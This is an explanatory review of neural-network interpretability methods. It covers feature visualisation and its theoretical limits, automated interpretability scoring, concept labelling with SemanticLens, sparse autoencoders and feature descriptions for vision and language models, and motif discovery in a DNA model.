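People can answer questions about a unit correctly even if its feature visualisations misrepresent how the network handles ordinary photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested feature visualisation without relying on people's answers. They compared how a network processes synthetic pictures with how it processes photographs, and worked out what one can logically infer from the input that activates a unit most.

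One paper defines a visualisation method as unreliable if someone can change a unit's pictures without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data, but its formula describes the reverse fault, where two units have the same pictures but behave differently. A program that returned a grey square for every unit would never have the first fault, because its pictures never change, but it would constantly have the second. A program that returned random photographs would do the opposite. The second fault matters more to someone who wants to infer a unit's behaviour from its pictures.

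People who can edit a network can make its synthesised or selected pictures misleading while barely changing its behaviour on test data. But most researchers study networks that nobody has tampered with, so it is more important to know whether their pictures are also misleading.

### Following an image through the network

Photographs of cats should activate many of the same units on their way through a network, such as units for paws or whiskers. If a synthetic picture of the "cat" neuron explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate those units as well. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on GoogLeNet. They used neurons in the last layer because each one stands for a known class. The check works like this:

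1. Pick ten classes at random and synthesise ten pictures for each class neuron, using the recipe of Olah and colleagues.
2. Collect ImageNet photographs of the same classes, and leave out those the network misclassifies.
3. Run all the images through the network and record the activations in each of its 138 layers and sub-layers.
4. For a pair of images, calculate the Spearman correlation between their activations in a layer. This replaces each activation with its rank, so the result is 1 if both images put the activations in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.
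5. Average the correlations for three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a photograph with a synthetic picture of its class.

The first two averages serve as the ends of a scale:

score = (s_picture − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

Suppose that in some layer, photographs of the same class have an average correlation of 0.5, photographs of different classes 0.3, and photographs with synthetic pictures 0.34. The score is then 0.04/0.2 = 0.2. A score of 1 would mean that the synthetic pictures resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble each other. (Geirhos and colleagues estimated that comparing all the photographs in all thousand classes would take about 1,800 years, so they sampled both classes and pairs.)

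The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where a photograph of a cat resembled a synthetic "cat" about as much as it resembled a photograph of a pizza or an aeroplane. The score rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

To test whether synthetic pictures scored badly just because they were unfamiliar to the network, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other sets of photographs as the baseline. One was a newer version of ImageNet, on which standard networks are 10 to 15 per cent less accurate, and the other contained only objects outside ImageNet's classes. Same-class photographs in both sets still resembled each other much more than synthetic pictures resembled photographs, except in the last few layers. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore doesn't explain the result, although synthetic pictures may be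 much more unfamiliar than these photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images. This conclusion is broader than their experiment, which covers one network, ten classes and one recipe. The experiment also covers only class neurons, whereas researchers mostly use feature visualisation to study units inside the network.

The measure may also be too strict. It compares activations position by position, so a picture with eyes in six places could score badly even if it activates the right channels. It counts the background too. Photographs of aeroplanes share a blue sky, so a picture that correctly leaves out the sky because the neuron does not respond to it would score lower. Averaging each channel over its positions and weighting it by its relevance to the class could test both objections.

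Still, a score near 0 in the middle layers is hard to justify. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good picture might differ from photographs in simple features such as edges, but some of the low-scoring layers respond to parts of objects, and the parts of a cat in a picture ought to resemble those of real cats.

Passing the check wouldn't prove that a picture is right either. Suppose every cow in the training data stands on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass but wrongly suggest that the unit detects cows.

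### Pictures that pass

*Feature Accentuation* directly addresses the check. Its method starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and maximises

a(τ(x)) − λ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖

where τ is a random transformation, as before, and h stands for the activations in one of the network's earlier layers. The second term penalises the image if the network begins to process it differently from the original photograph.

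The resulting images followed natural paths, as measured by a similar correlation. On average, they were closer to photographs of the class than those photographs were to each other, perhaps because the search exaggerates what the class has in common. With λ set to 0, the images moved away from natural paths and behaved more like ordinary feature visualisations.

Part of this success follows directly from the penalty, which keeps the activations in one layer close to those of a real photograph. Images made this way can still mislead. When the researchers started from a photograph of an iguana and maximised "school bus", the image changed substantially. A viewer might conclude that the network had detected something like a school bus in the iguana, although this was one of the classes the photograph inhibited most. The researchers therefore recommend adding an attribution map to hide changes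 in regions that didn't contribute to the original response.

Görgün and colleagues tested how often a ResNet50 assigned synthetic pictures of its own class neurons to the intended class. It did so for 21 per cent of the pictures from the older Fourier method, 29 per cent of those from MACO and 99.9 per cent of those from VITAL. They also mapped the activations just before the output in two dimensions for five breeds of dog. The real photographs formed five clusters and VITAL's pictures fell in the middle of them, while the Fourier pictures for all five breeds fell on one point away from the photographs.

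These results are encouraging, but they concern the end of the network's processing, where even the older pictures did better on Geirhos and colleagues' check. VITAL is designed to match the activations of real photographs but not where those activations occur, so it might still score poorly on a check that compares positions.

### What the extremes of a function reveal

A better search could produce pictures that the network processes along the same paths as natural images, but it wouldn't solve the more basic problem that we can infer very little about the rest of a function, even from its true maximum.

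Geirhos and colleagues treat a unit as a function f that takes an image and returns an activation between 0 and 1. They assume that the viewer gets the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values. This is generous, because viewers often see only highly activating images and a real search may miss the maximum. The viewer then has to predict f(x) for other images, whether exactly, approximately, or only as closer to the highest or the lowest activation.

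The viewer can always guess that f(x) is the midpoint between the two activations, which is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no rule guarantees a smaller error. For any rule and any two images, there is a unit with exactly those images and activations on which the rule's largest error is at least half the range. No rule can reliably tell which of the two activations f(x) is closer to, either.

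Two units that each look at a single number show why. Let x be the share of a photograph that fur covers, from 0 to 1, and let

A(x) = 0.1x + 1.8 max(0, x − 0.5)

B(x) = 1.9x − 1.8 max(0, x − 0.5)

| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A(x) | 0 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 1 |
| B(x) | 0 | 0.475 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 1 |

Both units have their lowest activation at x = 0 and their highest at x = 1, so their pictures are identical. But when fur covers half the photograph, A hardly responds and B is almost at its maximum. Any single prediction for x = 0.5 must be wrong by at least 0.45 for one of them. Moving A's middle value closer to 0 and B's closer to 1 raises this minimum error as close to 0.5 as one likes. The functions in the proof reach 0.5 exactly, but they have flat stretches, so many inputs tie for the highest activation. Over all values of x, the two activations differ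 by 0.45 on average.

The pictures correctly show that fur excites both units most, but they don't show how the units respond to inputs that excite them less. Channel 136 in ResNet-50 is a real example. It responds most to snowmobiles and more weakly to dogs, so its top images leave out much of its behaviour.

### Assumptions that would help

Knowing more about the unit could rule out some of the possibilities. Geirhos and colleagues worked through a range of assumptions:

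| What the viewer knows about f | What the two extreme images guarantee |
|---|---|
| It belongs to a neural network, trained or not | Nothing better than the midpoint guess |
| It is piecewise linear, or always rises with its inputs | Nothing better than the midpoint guess |
| It is convex (it never bends downwards) | Errors can still reach a quarter of the range |
| Its steepness has a known limit | Useful predictions if the limit is low |
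| It is linear, with several inputs | Exact prediction in some cases only |
| It is linear with one input, or constant | Exact prediction |

Knowing that f belongs to a neural network doesn't help, because A and B are both tiny networks. Knowing that it was trained doesn't help either if the training data could have been anything. For example, a perfectly trained network will learn A if the label is 1 with probability A(x), and it would learn B from different data. Knowing the actual data might help, but Geirhos and colleagues leave that as an open problem.

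A limit on steepness is more useful. In the fur example, suppose the activation can't change more than 1.5 times as fast as x. Then f(0.5) must lie between 0.25 and 0.75, and f(0.8) must be at least 0.7, so the viewer knows x = 0.8 produces a fairly strong response. If the limit is 1, only a straight line fits and every prediction is exact. If it is 2 or more, the midpoint guess again gives the best possible guarantee.

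Deep networks can be very steep, meaning that a small change in the input can change the output a lot, as adversarial examples show. Training a network to resist such examples tends to make it less steep. This fits the finding of Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel that synthetic pictures from a network trained this way helped people more than those from the ordinary version.

For linear units, the result also depends on how the search limits the input. If each pixel can range from −1 to 1, the earlier unit with weights (1, −2, 1) and another with weights (2, −1, 1) have the same best input, (1, −1, 1), with an activation of 4, and the same worst input, (−1, 1, −1), with an activation of −4. The two units therefore produce identical pictures, although an input of (1, 0, 0) gives 1 for the first and 2 for the second. If the search instead limits the input's Euclidean length to 1, the first unit's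 best input is (0.41, −0.82, 0.41), with an activation of 2.45. Multiplying this input by its activation recovers the weights, and therefore the unit's response to every input.

This suggests that people should find more linear units easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues tested the idea on 84 GoogLeNet units that they had data on from an experiment with people. They started activation maximisation from photographs that strongly activated each unit and measured how much the gradient changed direction from one step to the next. A perfectly linear unit would give the same gradient throughout. Units whose gradient changed direction less at the start were easier for people (a correlation of −0.36 between the change in direction and people's scores). But the correlation weakened when they included later steps, and another measure of linearity had almost no correlation with people's scores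 (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary, which seems right, since they highlight the strongest of several results.

### Worst cases and trained networks

The theorems prove that misleading units are possible, but not that training often produces them. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. They acknowledge that estimating how often training produces misleading units would require a much better theory of training than anyone has.

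The experiments with people suggest that trained units are usually easier to predict than the worst case. In the study by Borowski and colleagues, participants who saw synthetic pictures usually picked the more strongly activating photograph. Geirhos and colleagues point out that people's expectations may happen to match these units, and that for every unit they match, there is a possible unit for which they would be wrong. But such units needn't be common in real networks, and people also did well on average in the largest of these experiments, which covered randomly chosen units. However, both experiments used extreme photographs, and the theorems allow the most error between the extremes.

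*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) tests activation maximisation where the selectivity is already known, by applying gradient ascent to a model that predicts brain responses. For the fusiform face area, which is known to respond to faces, the search repeatedly produced face-like images. This supports the method, but the image with the highest activation wasn't clearly the most face-like. The paper recommends choosing a representative image by eye from several runs. That makes sense when the right answer is known, but for an unfamiliar unit, people could choose whatever matches their expectations. The paper also warns that optimised images lie outside the range of natural images, so they may reveal quirks of the model rather than what the brain region encodes.

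Defenders of feature visualisation have made both modest and ambitious claims for it. Erhan and colleagues hoped that a unit's preferred pattern would be "a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". Olah and colleagues wrote that the pictures would never give a satisfactory understanding by themselves and presented them as a building block to combine with other tools. The theorems hardly affect these modest claims, because a first approximation doesn't have to predict every activation. But Olah and colleagues also claimed that optimisation separates the causes of a unit's response from things that merely occur alongside them. The path check is evidence against this claim, and so is the experiment with partly covered photographs, in which synthetic pictures helped people no more than real ones.

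Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualisation useful for forming hypotheses rather than confirming them, and they recommend always combining it with other methods, including looking at real images from a dataset.

### Real photographs and relevance

Photographs selected from a dataset are natural images, so they pass the path check automatically, which removes the objection that the network processes them unnaturally. The theorems still apply, since two functions can easily share their five or ten highest points and differ elsewhere. Suppose a dataset has nine photographs in which fur covers from 10 to 90 per cent of the image, in steps of 10. A and B both rise steadily with x, so they rank all nine photographs in the same order, and even the complete ranking couldn't distinguish A from B.

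Printing the activations next to the photographs would distinguish A from B, because the top three photographs have activations of 0.81, 0.62 and 0.43 for A but 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 for B. The theorems limit what a researcher can infer from a unit's extremes, but the researcher can still measure the unit on images from across its range.

Zhou and colleagues go further by describing a unit with a whole distribution of images instead of a few extremes. In principle, this avoids the theorems, because their formula also works in reverse:

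a(x) = (1/β) log(q(x)/p(x)) + constant

In the earlier fur detector example, the shares of the three kinds of image changed by factors of about 0.47, 3.5 and 25.9, each about 7.4 times the one before. The natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2, so with β = 2, the activation must rise by 1 from each kind of image to the next, which matches the example. Someone who knew both distributions exactly could therefore recover the unit's activation on every natural image, up to an additive constant. But the people who rated these pictures saw four images per feature, far too few to estimate such shares.

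The same argument applies to RelMax, with relevance in place of activation. If a network's output is the activation of unit A, all the relevance goes to A and equals A(x). The same is true of B, so RelMax selects the same photographs for both units. Ranking separately for each class adds sets of photographs, but each set still comes from the top of a ranking.

Whether RelMax is unreliable in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues also depends on whether a unit's behaviour means only its activation or also its effect on the output. Suppose two channels always have the same activations, but one raises the score for "dog" and the other lowers it. ActMax gives them the same pictures, which is correct under the narrower meaning but a fault under the broader one. RelMax can distinguish the channels, but its pictures for a channel may change when only the later layers change, which would be a fault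 under the narrower meaning. The broader meaning suits RelMax better, but RelMax still isn't fully reliable, because rewriting a network without changing what it computes can alter the relevance of its units and therefore the photographs that RelMax selects.

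## Measurements over whole networks, including language models

The largest experiment with people covered 767 units in nine networks and cost at least 12,000 US dollars. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) estimated that testing every unit of 835 image models in the same way would cost more than a billion dollars. They therefore replaced the participants with a program and scored all of the more than 70 million units.

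### Scoring every unit

The program does the two-photograph task, with strongly and weakly activating reference images (E⁺ and E⁻) and one new photograph of each kind (q⁺ and q⁻). A model called DreamSim, which other researchers had tuned to match people's judgements of which images look alike, compares each new photograph with each reference image. If s(q, E) is the average similarity between a photograph and a set, the program calculates

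Δ = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−αΔ))

where p stands for the probability of a correct choice. The average of p over 20 pairs of photographs is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score.

Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.6 to the exciting images and 0.3 to the others, while q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.45. Then Δ = 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4. The constant α determines how much confidence a given Δ produces. Its published value is 0.16, and Δ seems to be divided by it. DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1, so Δ can't exceed 4, and multiplying it by 0.16 would limit scores to about 0.65, but some units score 0.99. Dividing 0.4 by 0.16 gives 2.5, so p is about 0.92.

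The researchers fitted α to 5 per cent of the 767 units that people had judged. Across all 767, the program's scores and people's scores had a correlation of 0.80. Even a perfect method would reach only about 0.82, because each human score is a noisy estimate from around 30 answers. The researchers also chose 42 units with very high scores and 42 with very low scores in each of two networks, then asked 236 people to judge them. People did best on the units the program had rated easiest and worst on those it had rated hardest. The correlation was 0.85, though a sample of only extremes makes a high correlation easier to get.

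The average scores of the 835 models ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet scoring highest. The best units scored about the same across models, so most of the difference came from the worst units. In some models the scores formed two groups, one barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A low average can therefore come from a subset of units that photographs hardly explain, while the rest are as easy to understand as those in other networks.

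More accurate classifiers had lower scores, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. The experiment with nine networks had found no clear relationship for photographs, but nine is too few to detect a moderate correlation. Zimmermann and colleagues saw the same pattern while training a ResNet-50. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined as the network became more accurate. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, which people understand easily, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

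The network also scored well above 0.5 before training, apparently because its units responded to colour. A unit with random weights can have top images that all look alike, so a high score doesn't mean the unit has learned anything or that the network uses it.

Scores also tended to be higher in wider layers, which fits the idea that a layer with more units needs fewer polysemantic ones. The correlation was 0.94 for convolutional and fully connected layers, but it comes from only five averages, each over many layers, so it doesn't show how well width predicts the score of any one layer.

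The program has the same limitation as the human task, because it takes its images from the two ends of the ranking. It would give identical scores to the two fur detectors A and B, which have the same top images but differ in the middle of the ranking. *AutoPsych* also replaces people with models such as DreamSim, but uses an odd-one-out task.

### Giving units names

A score shows how well the pictures work but not what is in them. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, used a second model to find out. Most of their experiments use Mobile-CLIP, which turns an image or a phrase into a list of numbers (a vector) in such a way that a photograph and a fitting caption get similar vectors. SemanticLens works as follows:

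1. Select the 30 images that activate a unit most.
2. Crop each one to the part the unit responds to, using the unit's CRP heatmap.
3. Turn every crop into a vector with the second model.
4. Average the vectors, so that the unit has a single vector of its own.

A researcher can then search the network for a word. For each unit, the program calculates the cosine similarity between the unit's vector and the word's vector, then subtracts the unit's similarity to an empty phrase to get its alignment with the word. A unit with a similarity of 0.26 to "watermark" and 0.22 to the empty phrase has an alignment of 0.04. In one analysis, Dreyer and colleagues left a unit unlabelled if its best alignment was below 0.025.

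ActMax supplies the images for the first step, and CRP crops them. CRP also separately measures how relevant each unit is for a class. The label therefore depends on what activates the unit, while the relevance depends on how the network uses it.

Dreyer and colleagues applied this to the class "ox" in a ResNet50 and listed the concepts they considered legitimate, such as curved horns, and those they considered accidental. Some relevant units matched none of the labels they first tried, and by looking at the pictures they found units for Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. They then generated images without an ox. Adding only an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart seldom led the network to predict "ox". When they combined all three, "ox" was among the network's top five predictions for over half the images.

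This search for faults is much more systematic than in the case of the watermark on the safe, where the researchers started from one odd heatmap. The generated images also test the cues themselves, without relying on relevance or labels.

However, removing the units that SemanticLens finds may not remove the fault. In a network that detects melanoma, Dreyer and colleagues labelled units for plasters, rulers and reddish skin, and switched off 40 of the 512 units in the second-to-last layer. When they gave clean photographs a red tint, accuracy on lesions other than melanoma still fell by over 20 per cent. Units with other labels, or with none, presumably carried some of the same information. Retraining the network on photographs with artificial plasters, rulers and red tints worked much better than switching off units.

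### When the second model is wrong

To test the labels, Dreyer and colleagues had an image generator, Stable Diffusion, draw 40 pictures for every possible label. They measured a unit's average activation a on each set and scored its label by

score = (a_label − a_lowest) / (a_highest − a_lowest)

If the pictures for a unit's label give an average activation of 6, and the averages for all the labels range from 1 to 11, the score is 0.5. They compared SemanticLens with CLIP-Dissect and with INVERT, which compares activations with existing annotations of the images. The labels came from three datasets: ImageNet, which supplied its class names, and Broden and PACO, which supplied finer labels for things such as parts, colours and textures. Some of the results were:

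| Layer and labels | Random label | SemanticLens | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, last block, class names | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| ResNet50, last block, Broden | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| VGG-16, last feature layer, Broden | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| ResNet50, first block, Broden | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The labels are far better than random ones in the last block of the ResNet50 but hardly better in the first, probably because the list contains few words for what units in the first block detect.

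The number of images also affected the labels, and the effect varied between networks. For two ResNets, the labels improved steeply up to about 15 images and levelled off soon afterwards. For two VGG networks, the labels were best with five images and got worse as Dreyer and colleagues added more, though the decline was small when they ranked the images by average rather than maximum activation. They suspect that the VGG units are less clear, so further images mainly add noise.

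For such units, averaging can produce a label that fits none of the images. Suppose a unit responds to dogs and to snowmobiles, and the second model gives dogs the vector (1, 0) and snowmobiles (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.71 with each. If "sled dog" has the vector (0.7, 0.7), its cosine with the average is 1, so the unit is labelled "sled dog" even if none of its images shows one.

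The second model adds errors of its own, so the score can change even when the networks under study do not. With the same units and the same way of selecting images, the average score was 0.54 with Mobile-CLIP, 0.52 with OpenAI's CLIP and 0.49 with a version of CLIP trained on the LAION dataset. Writing the bare label instead of "a photograph of" followed by the label lowered the Mobile-CLIP score to 0.50.

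Such errors are most misleading when a search finds nothing. Dreyer and colleagues report that no unit in the ResNet50 matched Angus or Hereford, two breeds of cattle, and suggest that more training data could fill the gap. But the search would also fail if the network distinguished the breeds and Mobile-CLIP didn't, or if the network represented a breed by a combination of units. The label test may miss some of these errors, since Stable Diffusion encodes its prompts with a CLIP text model, which could misrepresent the same words.

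### Two measures that disagree

SemanticLens also measures clarity, which is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of a unit's images. In studies with over 218 people, clarity and two related measures correlated with people's judgements at above 0.74. By these measures, a ResNet50 trained for 600 epochs (passes through the data) was easier to interpret than one trained for 90. Zimmermann and colleagues had found that interpretability fell during training.

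Both results could be correct, because the two methods measure different things. Dreyer and colleagues describe a unit in the less trained network that helps recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog whose white coat looks like a mop. The longer-trained network has a unit for the dog only. A measure of visual similarity could give the shared unit a high score, while a measure based on meaning would score the dog-only unit higher. The comparisons also cover different layers and training recipes. Anyone who claims that one network is more interpretable than another therefore needs to specify the measure, even if people's judgements support both measures.

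### Transformers and sparse autoencoders

A measure that works well on convolutional channels may not suit transformers, whose neurons are more often polysemantic. SemanticLens cropped images more roughly for vision transformers because it had no CRP method for them, although AttnLRP had already extended relevance to attention layers.

Sparse autoencoders address the polysemantic neurons directly. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), researchers trained one on every layer of three vision transformers. For each patch of an image, the autoencoder turns the layer's list of numbers x into a list of features z, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

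z = TopK(W(x − b))

x̂ = Vz + b

W, V and b are constants that the autoencoder learns, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. With k = 2, the list (0.2, 3.1, 0.4, 1.7) becomes (0, 3.1, 0, 1.7). Because only a few features can be active at once, training pushes each one towards representing a single thing.

The researchers mixed pictures of features with pictures of ordinary neurons, 640 for each layer, and rated how interpretable they were without knowing which was which. Sixteen people from outside the field also gave ratings. Both groups found the features clearly easier to interpret than the neurons in every layer. The features that were hard to interpret were mostly in the middle of the network, such as one that responded to the narrow space between two objects.

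Zimmermann and colleagues also compared two kinds of sparse autoencoder with the original layer of a vision model, and found no systematic difference in the Machine Interpretability Score. Their analysis was exploratory, and the two studies measured different things. A polysemantic neuron can get a high machine score if its top images all look alike and its other meanings appear only further down the ranking. A rating of how clear a theme is doesn't detect those meanings either, so neither result shows how features and neurons behave over their whole range.

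Whole images show features from the early layers poorly. If a feature's top image is a photograph of a street, the feature could be responding to almost anything in it, when the actual cause is a single patch of 16 × 16 pixels. The researchers therefore showed the patch with the highest activation and the most activating class alongside the top images. Early features that had seemed meaningless could then be interpreted. One detects L-shaped corners, but does not activate when the corner straddles two patches.

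Other features respond to a position, such as one row of the image, regardless of what appears there. Neither top images nor top patches would reveal this, because their contents have nothing in common. Averaging each feature's activation at each position over many images revealed these features.

To see whether the network uses the features, they estimated the effect of each one on the class score as

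effect ≈ gradient × (activation − median activation)

If a feature has an activation of 3, a median activation of 1 and a gradient of 0.5, its effect is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. Activation times gradient would give 1.5, because it also counts the activation the feature has on a typical image. This matters for features that are almost always active, which can have high relevance on every image without distinguishing any of them.

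They then kept the features with the largest effects at each layer and fixed the others at their median. Averaged over selections of different sizes, the kept features preserved 94 per cent of the class score in an ordinary vision transformer, while neurons selected in the same way preserved 61 per cent. This is better evidence for the features than the ratings are, because it doesn't depend on whether people recognise them.

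### Text that excites a neuron

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a neuron has one activation for each token. ActMax therefore searches for the snippets of text that activate the neuron most strongly. Synthesising an input is harder for text than for images, because a token can't be changed gradually the way a pixel's brightness can.

The choice of text can change what a neuron appears to respond to. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied BERT, a Google language model trained to fill in missing words. They searched several datasets for the sentences that most activated a neuron. The top sentences from one dataset often had an obvious theme, but those from another dataset had a different theme for the same neuron. Using a single dataset would therefore have misled researchers about what the neuron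 responds to.

The researchers traced the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences internally and partly to the datasets, each of which contains only a narrow range of possible English sentences. To illustrate the effect of the datasets, suppose a neuron's activation is s + r, where s measures how much a sentence is about sport and r how much it is about rain. In a collection of match reports, s varies a lot and r hardly at all, so the top sentences are all about sport. In a collection of weather forecasts, the top sentences are all about rain. Both descriptions of the neuron are correct, but each covers only half of what it responds to, and someone looking at one collection would see no sign of the other half.

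RelMax would have the same problem, since it also selects examples from a dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a description on several datasets, which takes little effort compared with finding the description.

### Descriptions written by language models

Large language models have far too many features for people to read all the snippets, so researchers use another language model to read them. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual procedure. One model reads the activations and writes a description, a second step scores it by how well it predicts activations, and the scores are combined over all features. OpenAI researchers introduced this approach in 2023 with GPT-4. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later made it about 150 times cheaper with a system called Delphi, in which the scoring model only needs to identify which passages activate the feature.

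The older scoring method requires a prediction at every token. In the version used in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a model gets the description and a document and rates each token from 0 ("nothing to do with the description") to 9 ("the strongest possible instance"). The description is good if the ratings rise and fall with the feature's real activations. This test is stricter than looking at top snippets because the description must also be right about weak and zero activations.

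*ScopeSAE* (2026) scores features without testing predictions. The researchers sent the top snippets of 100 features per method to GPT-4o, which returned a description and a score for each feature. They checked GPT-4o's answers against those of human annotators. The 100 features came from a pool that had already passed thresholds for activation and number of snippets, so the average score doesn't cover the features excluded from that pool. Since GPT-4o saw only the top snippets, a neuron like the one for sport and rain could get an excellent score.

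### What a feature does to the output

All these descriptions come from the inputs that activate a feature. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh et al., 2025) also considers the feature's effect on the model's output. For example, a feature in a language model might be active after the words "not only" and make the word "but" more likely later in the sentence. A description based only on its top snippets would mention "not only" and could miss the effect on "but".

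The researchers described features by their effects, using two methods. They multiplied a feature's direction by the matrix that converts the model's final layer into token scores, and listed the highest-scoring tokens. They also amplified the feature while the model processed some text, and recorded which tokens became more likely. Descriptions based on these tokens predicted the effects of amplifying a feature better than descriptions based on inputs, which were better at predicting when the feature was active. Combining the two kinds of description worked best on both tests. The tokens also helped the researchers find inputs that activated some features that had seemed "dead" because no known text activated them.

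The idea resembles relevance, which also depends on the layers after the unit, but relevance concerns one input and one output at a time. A simple case shows how they are connected. Suppose a feature adds its direction v, multiplied by its activation a(x), to the final layer, and token t has the score vector u_t. Leaving aside the rescaling that most models apply at the end, the feature contributes

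a(x) · (v · u_t)

to the score of t. The first method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues ranks tokens by v · u_t, which doesn't depend on the input. RelMax ranks inputs by the whole product for a fixed token.

Let v = (2, 1), and let the score vectors be (1, 1) for "but" and (−1, 0) for "dog". Then v · u_t is 3 for "but" and −2 for "dog". If the feature has activations of 2 and 5 on two texts, it contributes 6 and 15 to the score of "but", so the second text ranks first by relevance as well as by activation. For "but", RelMax and ActMax would always give the same order here, because the factor 3 is the same for every text. The two rankings can differ only if there are later layers between the feature and the scores that treat the feature differently on different texts.

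For a feature close to the output, ranking texts by relevance adds little to ranking them by activation, and listing the tokens the feature promotes is more useful. RelMax helps more with a feature in an early layer, because the many later steps may use the feature on one text but not on another, and a single list of tokens can't show this.

### Detecting and using DNA motifs

*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) provides the most direct test of the difference between detecting something and using it. It studies a convolutional network that takes a 512-letter stretch of zebrafish DNA and predicts how accessible that stretch is in 12 types of cell. The natural concepts here are motifs, which are short patterns of letters that particular proteins bind to.

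The researchers scored each unit by its highest activation anywhere in the sequence and by its CRP relevance for a cell type, summed over the sequence. They then tested whether a unit's scores added information about the measured differences between cell types beyond what the other units in the layer provided. Units that detect the same motif make each other look redundant in this test, so the researchers grouped similar units into a tree and tested whole groups before single units. The method limits the probability of making even one false selection.

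They first ran it on a simulation with 32 units, each a detector for one motif, where they knew which motifs affected the outcome and which units the network used:

| | Network uses the unit | Network ignores the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Motif affects the outcome | 8 units, found with activation and with relevance | 8 units, found with activation only |
| Motif has no effect | 8 units (shortcuts), not found | 8 units, not found |

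With enough data, testing activations correctly found all 16 units whose motifs affected the outcome, including the eight that the network ignored. Testing relevance correctly found only the eight of these that the network used.

Ranking the units by average relevance and keeping the top eight did much worse. About half of the selected units were shortcuts, because the network relied on them as much as on the others. Their attribution maps showed equally clean motifs, so nobody could have recognised the shortcuts from the maps.

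Whether it is a mistake to include the shortcuts depends on the question. A biologist who wants to know which motifs control the DNA should leave them out. Someone looking for Clever Hans features wants those units, so the plain ranking by relevance serves them better than the test. The test also does not exclude every shortcut. In a variation where some shortcut motifs usually occurred together with real motifs that the network ignored, testing relevance also selected those shortcuts once there was enough data.

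For the zebrafish network, the researchers tested relevance and selected 112 of the 352 units in its five convolutional layers. They had subtracted everything the 12 cell types share, so a unit that the network uses equally for all of them would not pass. They then compared the patterns in the selected units' attribution maps with a database of known motifs. Several first-layer units matched proteins with known roles in the right cells, such as GATA2 in the endoderm, the tissue that forms the gut. The statistical guarantee covers the selection of units but not this matching. However, the network had received no information about motifs in training, and the database lets the researchers check the patterns without relying on their own reading of a picture.
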